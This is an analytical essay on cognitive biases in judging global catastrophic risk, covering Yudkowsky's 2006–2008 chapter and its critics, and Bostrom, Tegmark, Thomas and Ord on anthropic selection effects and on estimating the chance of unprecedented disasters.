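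Jaynes had predicted that AI would keep producing trivial and often wrong results until the field admitted that its break with Bayesian theory was a disastrous error. The networks' results are hard to call trivial. He was closer to the truth about confidence factors, since the networks' predictions are ordinary probabilities that add up to 1.

A network can predict words well without reasoning consistently about the world. An exact Bayesian reasoner reaches the same posterior whatever order the evidence arrives in, because the product of the likelihood ratios doesn't depend on their order. Training on text doesn't require a network to have this property or a stable utility function.

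It also can't meet the standard Yudkowsky set for himself. Engineers choose a network's structure and training method largely because they have worked before, and no one can show that the billions of resulting numbers are the only correct ones. Builders rely heavily on watching what such a system does to judge whether it is safe. The programmer in the 2003 example did the same with his selfish AI, but its good behaviour was no evidence that it was safe.

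## Which biases were said to distort judgments of global catastrophe?

The programmer with the selfish AI trusted his bad theory of morality far more than he should have. Psychologists had been measuring such overconfidence for decades. Yudkowsky (2006) gathered their results in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, for people who estimate the risk of disasters on the scale of human extinction. He wrote it and a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković were editing. When he circulated drafts of both chapters that June, he advised people to read the one on biases first. The economist Robin Hanson replied that it was excellent, but he was more critical of the AI chapter.

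Yudkowsky began by remarking that few people want to destroy the world, since even villains need somewhere to enjoy their gains. He concluded that if anyone does destroy it, they will probably do so by mistake.

He then imagined an explosive called Substance P, which could wreck the planet if a strong radio signal set it off. A worried woman phones the expert who discovered it and has studied it for thirty years. The expert estimates the critical signal strength at about 4,000 terawatts. She asks for a 98 per cent confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value 98 times in 100. He gives a range of 500 to 80,000 terawatts and says he is 99 per cent sure of each bound. When she asks about 10 terawatts, he says that is impossible.

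The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first major attempt to put probabilities on nuclear accidents, used the same method of questioning experts. Yudkowsky counted at least two major mistakes in this method. The one he named outright was that the caller asked for a best guess before she asked for the limits. People who do this start from the guess and move outwards until the numbers begin to sound implausible, and they stop too soon. The other mistake is presumably that she took "99 per cent sure" at face value, since he later used the same kind of limits to show how often people who say this are wrong.

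### Disasters that nobody remembers

More English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but most people guess the opposite, because words that start with R are easier to recall. This bias, called the availability heuristic, also affects how people judge dangers. In a 1978 study, people thought that accidents killed as many Americans as disease did, when disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought murder killed more Americans than diabetes or stomach cancer. In a follow-up study, researchers counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors correlated strongly with the papers' coverage (0.85 and 0.89).

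People make the opposite error about floods. Those who live on flood plains often refuse insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily. A geographer who studied them in 1962 called them "prisoners of their experience", who treat the worst flood they have seen as the worst possible. Dams can make this worse by stopping small floods. People then feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the rare flood that gets through does so much damage that the average yearly damage rises.

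Yudkowsky inferred that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. The published version, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), adds a near miss that Ćirković had pointed out. The Toba volcano erupted around 73,000 BCE, and genetic evidence suggests that only a few thousand people survived. There is no written record of the eruption, so it doesn't come to mind when people judge the risk of extinction.

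The flood research gives this inference some support, and so does *High Stakes Decision Making*, which reports that people and firms often treat an unlikely but serious loss as if its probability were zero. In laboratory experiments on insurance, many people offered nothing for cover. But the losses in these studies were familiar, and availability can also make people overestimate a risk, as it did with murder, which newspapers covered heavily. Many films have shown the end of the world, but newspapers have had no real case to report, and the experiments don't show which of these has more influence.

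*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, after a disaster, that one could have seen it coming. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth gave five groups of students an account of a conflict in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas. They told four of the groups how it had ended, giving each a different outcome, and told the fifth no outcome. They asked all the students what chance they would have given each outcome in advance. Each of the four groups gave the outcome it had been told a much higher chance than any other group did.

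Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias using a real legal case about a city that had decided not to hire a watcher for its drawbridge. One group saw only what the city had known at the time. A second group also learned that the bridge had later blocked the river and caused a flood. Participants were told that the city was negligent if it could have foreseen a chance of flooding above 10 per cent. In the first group, 76 per cent thought a flood too unlikely to justify precautions, while 57 per cent of the second group found the city negligent. A third group knew about the flood but was told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56 per cent of them found negligence. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* gives 56.9 per cent for both groups that knew about the flood, so telling people to avoid hindsight bias had no effect.

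The groups also reviewed the evidence in different settings. According to *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, it was presented as an administrative hearing to the people who didn't know about the flood and as a trial to the others. That difference may explain some of the gap, but probably not much of it, since most later studies of negligence also find a hindsight effect in students and potential jurors, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*.

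It is harder to say how much of the effect is a mistake. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that an outcome can be real evidence of how likely it was. Suppose a juror can't tell whether the chance of a flood was 2 per cent or 18 per cent, and thinks the lower figure three times as likely. Her estimate is 6 per cent, under the threshold. A flood is nine times as likely if the higher figure is right, so learning that one happened shifts her odds from 3 to 1 for the lower figure to 3 to 1 for the higher. Her estimate is now 14 per cent, and she has applied Bayes' theorem correctly. She would be wrong only if she forgot that the city had to decide without this evidence.

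Hindsight bias can affect judgments of extinction risks only indirectly, through the lessons people draw from smaller disasters, because nobody would be left to look back on an extinction. Yudkowsky's example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold. Engineers had seen warning signs, but to prevent the disaster without hindsight, NASA would have had to deal with every warning that looked equally serious at the time. It now seems obvious which warnings NASA should have dealt with. People who overlook the others think that prevention takes little effort and that they will recognise the next danger in time.

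He also borrowed the term *Black Swans* from the former trader Nassim Taleb for rare events so large that they outweigh everything else. One of his examples is an investment that earns $10 with a probability of 98 per cent and loses $1,000 with a probability of 2 per cent. It loses $10.20 a round on average, but about half the people who hold it for 34 rounds will not see a loss. Similarly, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund run partly by Nobel laureates, had borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own when markets moved in 1998 in a way its model had treated as practically impossible. Unlike extinction, such a loss can leave survivors who learn from it.

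### Stories with too many details

Tversky and Kahneman gave 88 students a description of a woman named Linda. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and she had studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students ranked eight statements about her by probability. In 89 per cent of cases, they ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". That ranking can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The description sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller, so the students seem to have judged how well each statement fitted Linda instead of how likely it was. Psychologists call this shortcut *representativeness* and the resulting error the conjunction fallacy.

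Yudkowsky had posted an early version of this part to SL4 on 3 May 2006. It used a simpler experiment in which 142 students compared only the two statements about bank tellers, and 85 per cent made the same choice. Loosemore (2006) objected about two hours later in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*. In ordinary conversation, he wrote, a person who hears "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" will take the shorter statement to mean that she isn't a feminist, and on that reading the students made no mistake.

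The objection is reasonable, but in the August draft Yudkowsky restored a gambling experiment that answers it. The experimenters described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence came up somewhere in 20 rolls. The choices were RGRRR, GRGRRR and GRRRRR. The second has the most green, and 65 per cent of 125 students chose it. But it is the first with an extra green at the front, so anyone who wins with the second would also have won with the first. Starting from any given roll, the chances are 0.82 per cent for the first and 0.55 per cent for the second. A misreading of the word "and" could hardly explain this choice. According to the version posted in May, 76 per cent of the students accepted the argument and switched when the experimenters pointed out the mistake.

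The fallacy affects forecasts too. One group of professional analysts estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. A separate group estimated the probability of a break in relations for any reason, and gave a lower figure. In an experiment that Yudkowsky left out of the August draft, students thought that an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned over 1,000 people was more likely than such a flood anywhere in North America. Loosemore suggested that the people asked about a flood had not thought of earthquakes. He may well be right, but their estimate was still too low, and people who overlook causes of a flood could easily overlook causes of something as unfamiliar as extinction.

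Vivid detail can also affect what people will pay. Business students who were about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would give for insurance against terrorism:

| What the insurance would cover | Average offer |
|---|---|
| The flight from Thailand to the United States | $17.19 |
| The flights in both directions | $13.90 |
| The whole trip | $7.44 |

The students offered less for insurance that covered more, presumably because a particular flight is easier to picture than "the whole trip". *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) describes the choices in its studies as hypothetical, so the students probably didn't have to pay what they offered. But it also reports signs of the same effects in real insurance markets.

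From this Yudkowsky guessed that people might pay more for diplomacy to stop China starting a war with nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines) than for a defence against a nanotechnological attack from anyone. No experiment had tested this. His warning about detailed reassurances was better supported. Someone may say that nanotechnology is safe because a United Nations commission will develop it first, keep it from spreading until a shield is ready, build a shield that stops every attack, and keep all this going for ever. Each added step makes the story sound more convincing but makes it less likely to come true, because all the steps have to succeed.

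The arithmetic is easy to check. If a plan needs seven steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that they all succeed is

0.9⁷ = 0.48

so the plan will probably fail. If there are seven dangers and each has a 10 per cent chance of striking, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52

Tversky and Kahneman had found that people usually overestimate the probability that several things will all happen and underestimate the probability that at least one of them will. Yudkowsky pointed out that extinction in the next century is the second kind of event, because any one of several disasters could cause it, including one that nobody has thought of.

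Both figures assume that the steps and the dangers are independent. If the seven dangers always strike together, the chance that any of them strikes is only 10 per cent, and if no two can ever happen together, it is 70 per cent. The argument also gives no estimate of the individual risks. Each disaster scenario is itself a chain of steps, and if each of seven scenarios needs seven steps that each have an even chance of happening, then each scenario has a probability of 0.8 per cent and the chance that at least one happens is about 5 per cent. The chance of extinction is at least as high as the chance of its most likely cause, but someone who wants to know whether it is 5 per cent or 52 still has to study the causes.

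The conjunction rule is a law of probability, so it applies to extinction without any analogy. It is less useful in a dispute about a particular forecast. Yudkowsky used it in his May message against the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, which he thought contained "far, far too many details to be true". He noted that somebody creating AI is more probable than somebody creating it by copying the design of the human brain. But he admitted that his criticism would have no force until he showed that a particular detail was wrong, since a physics textbook is full of details too. Loosemore added that futurists often list several trends that might each contribute to an outcome, without claiming that all of them must occur. Adding reasons of this kind makes a forecast stronger.

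### Stray numbers and films

The caller's first mistake with the Substance P expert, asking for his best guess too early, comes from *anchoring*. Tversky and Kahneman showed people a spinning wheel that stopped at either 15 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then what the percentage was. The median answer was 25 for people who had seen 15 and 45 for people who had seen 65, although everyone could see that the number was random. Offering money for accuracy did not change the effect.

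Even an implausible anchor can influence people's answers. Other researchers asked when Einstein first visited the United States, and an anchor of 1215 or 1992 affected the answers about as much as 1905 or 1939 did. A supermarket sign reading "Limit 12 per customer" led shoppers to buy more soup. Anchors affected people more when they were busy or in a hurry, and people who had been influenced usually denied it.

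Yudkowsky then turned to journalism about AI, which often mentioned the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to wipe out humanity. If a number on a wheel can change people's estimates, he asked, how much more could a whole film do? He didn't think reporters mistook the films for prophecy. He thought they used them as they would use a historical case, as something that had happened once and might happen again. He named this mixture of anchoring and availability "generalization from fictional evidence". Fiction is a poor guide because writers choose events for the sake of the story, and they fill it with concrete detail, which makes a prediction less likely to come true. (Bostrom had proposed a related "good-story bias" in 2001.)

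Anchoring applies directly to the expert, who estimates a number after thinking about another one, as people did in the experiments. The argument about films is much more speculative. None of the anchoring experiments Yudkowsky cited measured how a film affects a forecast, and a film doesn't supply a number to start from. It is also unclear which way a film would push a forecast. A person who has watched *The Terminator* might find dangerous AI easier to imagine, or might dismiss a serious warning because it reminds her of a film. Yudkowsky also mentioned that audiences might get used to seeing the world saved at the end.

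He was right, though, that a film is not evidence, and that point doesn't depend on any experiment. The studio would have made *The Terminator* whether or not AI was going to be dangerous, so the film's likelihood ratio is about 1.

### Feelings about technologies and large numbers

People often judge risks by whether they have a good or bad feeling about something, a shortcut called the *affect heuristic*. In one study, people rated their support for new airport safety equipment on a scale from 0 to 20. Equipment that would save 150 lives scored 10.4 on average, while equipment that would save 98 per cent of 150 lives scored 13.6. The second option would save three fewer lives, but saving 98 per cent sounds very good, and people have nothing to compare 150 lives with when they see that number alone.

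Melissa Finucane and her colleagues tested whether people use one overall feeling to judge both the risks and the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. They gave participants information about either the risks or the benefits, but not both. People who read that the risks were high thought the benefits were lower, and people who read that the benefits were low thought the risks were higher. Time pressure made the link between the two judgments much stronger. Financial analysts judged unfamiliar stocks in a similar way, rating them as either safe with high returns or risky with low ones. With stocks they knew, they expected the riskier ones to have higher returns, as economists would.

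This is some of the most relevant evidence in the chapter because the participants were judging real technologies. Yudkowsky reasoned that people know very little about future technologies, so they are likely to judge them by a general feeling. He used himself as an example. When he first thought about such technologies, he expected more good from AI than from any other, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". After working through the problems, he still expected the same benefits, but the most powerful technologies now seemed the hardest to make safe. He thought this was what one should expect. The experiments show that people let their judgments of benefits and risks influence each other, not that more powerful technologies are harder to make safe. Someone who assumes that a very useful technology must be very dangerous is also letting one judgment influence the other.

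*Scope neglect* concerns the size of a disaster. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds drowning in oil ponds, and told each group a different number of birds:

| Birds saved each year | Average offer | Offer per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

Kahneman and his colleagues thought that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and base their offer on how that image makes them feel. Others have suggested that people pay to feel good about having helped, or have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment" whatever the question is.

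People are similarly insensitive to the number of human lives at stake. When researchers raised the stated number of yearly deaths from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 per 1,000 people, the average offer rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. In another study, multiplying the lives saved by ten had no effect. Yudkowsky concluded that when a possible death toll goes from 10 million to 100 million, people don't become ten times as determined to prevent it.

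Scope insensitivity seems well supported, though some of it is reasonable. A person who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds may not have $8,000 to spend on 200,000. But a limited budget doesn't explain why she would offer only $8 more. The error would matter a lot in an expected-utility calculation. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 6 billion people then alive amounts to 6 million expected deaths. If she cares about 6 billion deaths only as much as she should care about 60 million, she will value prevention at a hundredth of what her own principles require.

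Scope neglect distorts how much people care about a danger rather than how likely they think it is, so it might explain why someone who accepts that a risk is real does little about it. Yudkowsky also wanted to count everyone who might live in the future, across "all the stars in all the galaxies". Someone who declines to count them disagrees with him about ethics, and scope neglect experiments about saving birds cannot show that she is mistaken.

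He also suspected that people think differently when the subject is extinction. People who would be horrified by a plan to wipe out Britain will calmly discuss the death of everyone, and some who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He called this an anecdotal observation. He wrote that psychologists had not yet studied how people think about existential risks, and that they should.

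### How often "99 per cent sure" is wrong

In a follow-up to the research on causes of death, people chose the more common of two causes and gave odds that they were right. They were fairly well calibrated up to odds of 3 to 1. Above that, their accuracy rose much less than their confidence. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 per cent of the time. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90 per cent of the time, so they should have given odds of about 9 to 1.

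Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked for ranges instead, with questions such as how many eggs the United States produces in a year. Each person gave a lower and an upper limit, and the researchers counted a surprise whenever the true figure fell outside them:

| Limits that people gave | Surprises if calibrated | Actual surprises |
|---|---|---|
| 99% sure of each limit | 2% | 42.6% |
| 99.9% sure of each limit | 0.2% | 40% |
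| "Minimum" and "maximum" | Almost none | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" | Almost none | 38% |
| 99% sure, before training | 2% | 34% |
| 99% sure, after training | 2% | 19% |

The wording made little difference, which suggests that people were not working out a separate range for each level of confidence. Training helped a good deal but still left almost ten times as many surprises as there should have been.

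Experts did no better on their own subjects. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before the clay beneath it gave way, and each gave a range that they thought had a 50 per cent chance of including the answer. None of the ranges included it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, this would have happened 1 time in 128. In another study, doctors examined 1,531 patients with coughs. They gave the patients they thought most likely to have pneumonia an average probability of 88 per cent, but fewer than 20 per cent of those patients had it.

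People are also overconfident about when they will finish a task, an error known as the *planning fallacy*. Psychology students near the end of their theses expected to finish in 33 days on average, or 48 if everything went as badly as it could. They took an average of 55 days. In a similar study, only 45 per cent of students finished a project by the date they had been 99 per cent sure of meeting.

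The expert on Substance P gave the same kind of limits as the people in Alpert and Raiffa's experiment. If he were as badly calibrated as they were, and the true figure were as likely to fall below his limits as above them, there would be about a 21 per cent chance that a signal under 500 terawatts could set off the explosive, not the 1 per cent he estimated. His thirty years' experience might make him better calibrated than they were, but the engineers had experience too.

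Yudkowsky suggested that when an expert calls a disaster "a million to one" without accident records or a well-confirmed model, the real odds are probably more like twenty to one. He said this was not an exact conversion, and it can't be used as one. If an expert gave million-to-one odds to each of a hundred mutually exclusive ways the world might end next year, and we raised each to twenty to one, their probabilities would add up to 476 per cent. The experiments are a good reason not to rely on the expert's "million", but they don't show what the right odds are. They are an equally good reason to doubt someone who is 99 per cent sure that disaster is coming.

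### When nobody else seems worried

The last bias in the chapter, bystander apathy, comes from social psychology. In 1969 Bibb Latané and John Darley described experiments in which smoke came under the door of a room where people were waiting. Of those waiting alone, 75 per cent left to report it, but when three people waited together, someone reported it only 38 per cent of the time. If each of the three had been as likely to act as a person alone, someone would have reported it 98 per cent of the time. When a participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, the figure fell to 10 per cent. A student who seemed to be having a seizure got help 85 per cent of the time when there was one bystander and 31 per cent of the time when there were five.

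Psychologists usually give two explanations for bystander apathy. Each person in a group feels less responsible, and each looks at the others to see whether there is an emergency. Everyone tries to look calm while they check, so everyone sees calm faces and decides that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky saw the same thing when people asked him, as they often did, why more people weren't doing something about an existential risk if it was real. He suggested that perhaps they were all asking that question and waiting to see how everyone else reacted.

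This is only an analogy. People in a smoky room have a few minutes and all see the same things. People who hear about an extinction risk have years to look into it, and some of them know far more than others. If specialists have studied the risk and are not worried, their calm is better evidence than the calm of people in a smoky room.

Yudkowsky also suggested that people may do nothing about the risk of global catastrophe because they are overconfident, remember no past extinctions, prefer charities that make them feel good, or look harder for reassuring arguments than for alarming ones. All of these could be true, but people would also do nothing if the risk were not real, so their inaction can't help to show that it is.

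### The danger of knowing about biases

In 1960 Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a secret rule, and let them test other sets of three until they were sure what it was. Someone who thought the rule was "numbers increasing by two" would try 8-10-12, hear that it fitted, and confidently announce that rule. The real rule was that the numbers had to go up. Only 21 per cent of participants got it right, because most tested only sets they expected to fit. This is *confirmation bias*, and it is stronger when people care about the answer.

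Yudkowsky worried most about a form of it in which people examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. Suppose two people start with even odds on some question and hear the same six independent arguments, three on each side, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. A fair listener would end at even odds. But if the two favour opposite sides and each finds reasons to reject the three arguments she dislikes, one ends at 8 to 1 in favour and the other at 8 to 1 against.

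Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found this pattern when they gave students arguments about gun control and affirmative action. A balanced set of arguments made the students' views more extreme. The students who knew most about politics were the most biased, because they were better at finding faults in what they didn't want to believe. The results confirmed all six of the researchers' hypotheses, and Yudkowsky imagined a reader dismissing the study as the researchers' own confirmation bias. In that case, he wrote, "I have actually harmed you", because he would have taught the reader a new way to reject evidence. He said he never discussed the research on overconfidence without first explaining confirmation bias, because people would otherwise use the overconfidence research only against their opponents.

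Yudkowsky ended with a warning that any true but uncomfortable idea will seem to fit some psychological error. A critic should therefore find the factual mistakes in an argument before explaining why someone made them. If there are none, the psychology doesn't matter. Someone has to study astronomy to know how often asteroids hit the Earth, even if a critic could call a novel about an asteroid strike immature and alarmist. Yudkowsky thought the journalist Joel Garreau had put psychology before facts when he seemed to treat a slow rise in machine intelligence as a more grown-up idea than a fast one, even though the speed was a technical question. The admiring blog post *Heuristics and Biases*, by a friend of Yudkowsky's, closed by quoting his warning about psychological errors.

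For the same reason, Yudkowsky didn't think psychologists could check a physicist's work on a possible catastrophe if they couldn't read the equations. He wanted the same person to know both the physics and the psychology. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, for example, yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because the bomb's designers had left out a reaction in one form of lithium. Someone who knew about overconfidence might have asked them to allow for a larger explosion, but only a person who knew nuclear physics could have found the missing reaction.

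The argument with Loosemore shows how hard this advice is to follow. Loosemore ended his May message by suggesting that researchers who admired probability so much might be unable to see evidence against their view, because people find revising their beliefs too painful. When the quarrel resumed in August, he said that he had tried the die problem and picked the sequence with the most green. Yudkowsky correctly replied that this was the standard result and that psychologists explained it in just this way. He added that they already regarded such shortcuts as useful, which was part of what Loosemore had been arguing.

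But Yudkowsky spent much of the message, sent on 25 August, arguing that Loosemore didn't know the field of heuristics and biases. Loosemore had named several researchers who he said would agree with him. Yudkowsky looked up two of them, found no papers of theirs on heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore had never heard of the field. The draft dated six days later advises readers to be "very careful not to have too much fun accusing others of biases".

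## How can anyone estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened?

Psychologists knew that the engineers' ranges for the embankment were too narrow because the clay eventually gave way. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction this way. No one would be left to check it after an extinction, and humanity's survival would be consistent with almost any estimate short of certainty.

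Bostrom had worked on this problem for several years before he edited Yudkowsky's chapters. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), whose first version dates from 2001, defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He argued that the ordinary ways of managing danger fail against such risks. People learned to handle epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by trial and error, and their fears, institutions and moral rules grew out of that experience. An existential disaster would leave no chance to recover from the first error, so people have to foresee the danger and pay for precautions before they have seen it happen.

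Bostrom made a partial exception for asteroids, because small ones hit the Earth and help scientists estimate how often large ones will. Most of the other dangers on his list had no milder version to learn from, so he relied on the best subjective estimate available. His example was the first atomic explosion, which some people then feared might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but he still counted it as an existential risk. He took the Bayesian view that probability depends on what people know, and people at the time had to act on what they knew.

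Subjective estimates can be biased, and Bostrom suggested one bias that psychologists had not tested. If films and novels shape which futures seem realistic to people, people will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. He called this the *good-story bias*, and asked readers when they had last seen a film in which humanity dies out without warning and nothing replaces it. Correcting for the bias would shift probability towards duller disasters and might raise the total probability of disaster. Yudkowsky later complained that people treat *The Terminator* as a precedent, whereas Bostrom was more concerned about the disasters that screenwriters leave out.

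Bostrom was also more cautious than Yudkowsky about the psychology, and found the evidence on how people judge risks ambiguous. About three-quarters of motorists think they drive more safely than the typical driver, but one recent study suggested that the public estimates risks fairly rationally. He warned that even firm evidence about personal risks might not apply to existential ones.

He nevertheless thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He showed no calculation and set no date, so nobody could ever score this forecast. He added that even a 1 per cent chance would deserve serious attention.

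### Does survival show that the world is safe?

Humans have survived for at least 200,000 years and life for nearly 4 billion, and Bostrom thought this record could make natural extinction seem less likely than it is. Suppose life on most Earth-like planets dies out before intelligence evolves. If there are enough such planets, intelligence will still evolve on a few, and any observer must live on one of those. She will find an unbroken record of survival whether the hazards were large or small. This is an *observation selection effect*, which arises here because only survivors can collect the evidence.

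*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a toy model in which a planet has a 50 per cent chance of a huge volcanic eruption and life has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Of 100 such planets, 50 have no eruption, 5 have one and survive, and 45 lose all their life. Only 5 of the 55 planets with survivors, or 9 per cent, have had an eruption, so survivors who took that figure as the risk would badly underestimate it. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that estimates from historical frequencies are too low in this way for any disaster that can destroy its observers.

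Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes this. The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out what a person learns from being alive at all. To see his point, compare the dangerous planets with safer ones, where the chance of an eruption is 10 per cent:

| What happens | 100 dangerous planets | 100 safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 50 | 90 |
| Eruption, life survives | 5 | 1 |
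| Eruption, life ends | 45 | 9 |

A geologist thinks her planet is equally likely to be dangerous or safer, and she finds no trace of an eruption. If she takes her survival for granted, she considers only planets with survivors. Of these, 50 of the 55 dangerous planets and 90 of the 91 safer ones have clean records, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and she learns very little. If she also counts her survival as evidence, she compares the 50 in 100 dangerous planets that have both survivors and a clean record with the 90 in 100 safer ones that do. The probability that her planet is dangerous then falls from 50 to 36 per cent. A Martian watching from a safe distance would reach the same figure.

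Thomas explains the disagreement with a fishing net. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so she learns nothing about small fish by catching only large ones. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is a sign that the pond has no small fish, even though Sarah couldn't have caught one in either case. A filter is evidence only if it is related to what she wants to know, and survival is related to danger because safe planets produce more survivors.

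His argument is hard to fault, though it depends on how people should reason about their own existence. When Rose (2024) posted the paper for discussion, a commenter named Trammell tested it with the two standard rules. One treats a person as a random pick from all the people who exist, and the other also gives more weight to worlds with more people. In a simple case where the annual extinction risk was either 50 or 10 per cent, both rules lowered the probability of the higher risk from 50 to 36 per cent. To keep that probability at 50, Trammell needed a rule that picks a date first and then considers only the worlds where someone is alive then. He thought nobody had argued for that rule. An earlier forum essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had also concluded that historical frequencies are probably fine to use, though its writer worried about having missed something, since so many clever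 people believed the opposite.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, took the selection effect seriously and measured how much damage it could do. If the chance of extinction is μ a year, the probability of surviving t years is about

e^(−μt)

If the natural risk of human extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had only about one chance in a million of surviving the 200,000 years they have, so the risk is almost certainly lower than that. It is probably also below 1 in 87,000 a year, since at that rate they would have had one chance in ten of surviving that long.

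They then allowed for the time a species needs to become capable of science. If it gets there by a lucky step that could happen in any year, the selection effect is small and could never raise the bounds by more than a factor of two. At an extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, most species die out early, and the few that reach science do so within about 1,000 years. Their scientists would look back on a history much shorter than humanity's 200,000 years.

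Our record of survival is nearly worthless as evidence only if science always takes about the same long time to develop. If it took exactly 195,000 years, every species with scientists would have survived that long, and only our last 5,000 years would count as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found this implausible, because chance plays a part in almost every biological and cultural process. So our survival is decent evidence about the risk from volcanoes and asteroids, but not about the risk from nuclear war or engineered diseases, which our ancestors never faced.

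### Earth's late formation

In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark looked for evidence undistorted by the selection effect. A new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory had raised fears that a collision might destroy the planet by making a black hole or a lump of "strange matter" that converts everything it touches into more strange matter. A collision might also trigger *vacuum decay*, in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and a bubble of destruction spreads at the speed of light. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and Earth has survived. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom 2005) argued that, because of the selection effect, Earth's survival could not rule out even the possibility that a typical region of space is sterilised every 10,000 years.

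For most of these disasters they could look at other planets, which could have been destroyed without harming us. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Vacuum decay is harder, because the bubble would reach us at the same time as the light from any neighbour it destroyed, so they used Earth's age instead. If vacuum decay strikes a region once every τ years on average, the region's probability of lasting t years is e^(−t/τ). With τ at 1 billion years, a region would be 60 times as likely to last 5 billion years as 9.1 billion. Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, and many habitable planets are older. If vacuum decay were common, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours.

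Tegmark and Bostrom combined this formula with astronomers' estimates of when habitable planets formed. They ruled out an average interval between disasters shorter than 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, and one shorter than 1.1 billion with 99.9 per cent. The Brookhaven safety report suggested that nature would cause such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the collider's risk below one in a trillion a year, which they called "reassuringly small".

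In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (Kent, 2005), the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that the formula wrongly starts counting at the Big Bang, long before Earth existed. If a hazard begins only when a planet forms, as with asteroid strikes, early and late planets are equally likely to last long enough for observers to evolve, so Earth's formation date is not evidence about the hazard. The objection holds for most of the disasters on the list but not for vacuum decay, which would ruin a region for any planet that might have formed there later. In the longer version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and take their final bound from vacuum decay.

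Kent also criticized the last step. On the most conservative assumptions, the Brookhaven report showed only that nature causes these events 10 times as often as a collider, not 1,000 times. Most physicists thought those assumptions were unlikely, but nobody had shown that the chance of their being true was far below one in a trillion, as a claim of a one-in-a-trillion risk would require.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

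Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this kind of objection into a general method. When a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The laws of probability then require

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

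Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The first term is still about one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, so the total is about a hundred times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

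The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster given a flaw:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance | Compared with the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 times higher |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 100 times higher |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | Twice as high |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | The same |

Ord and colleagues used the first row as their example. They had some evidence for the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. A statistical model of retractions in medical journals suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right.

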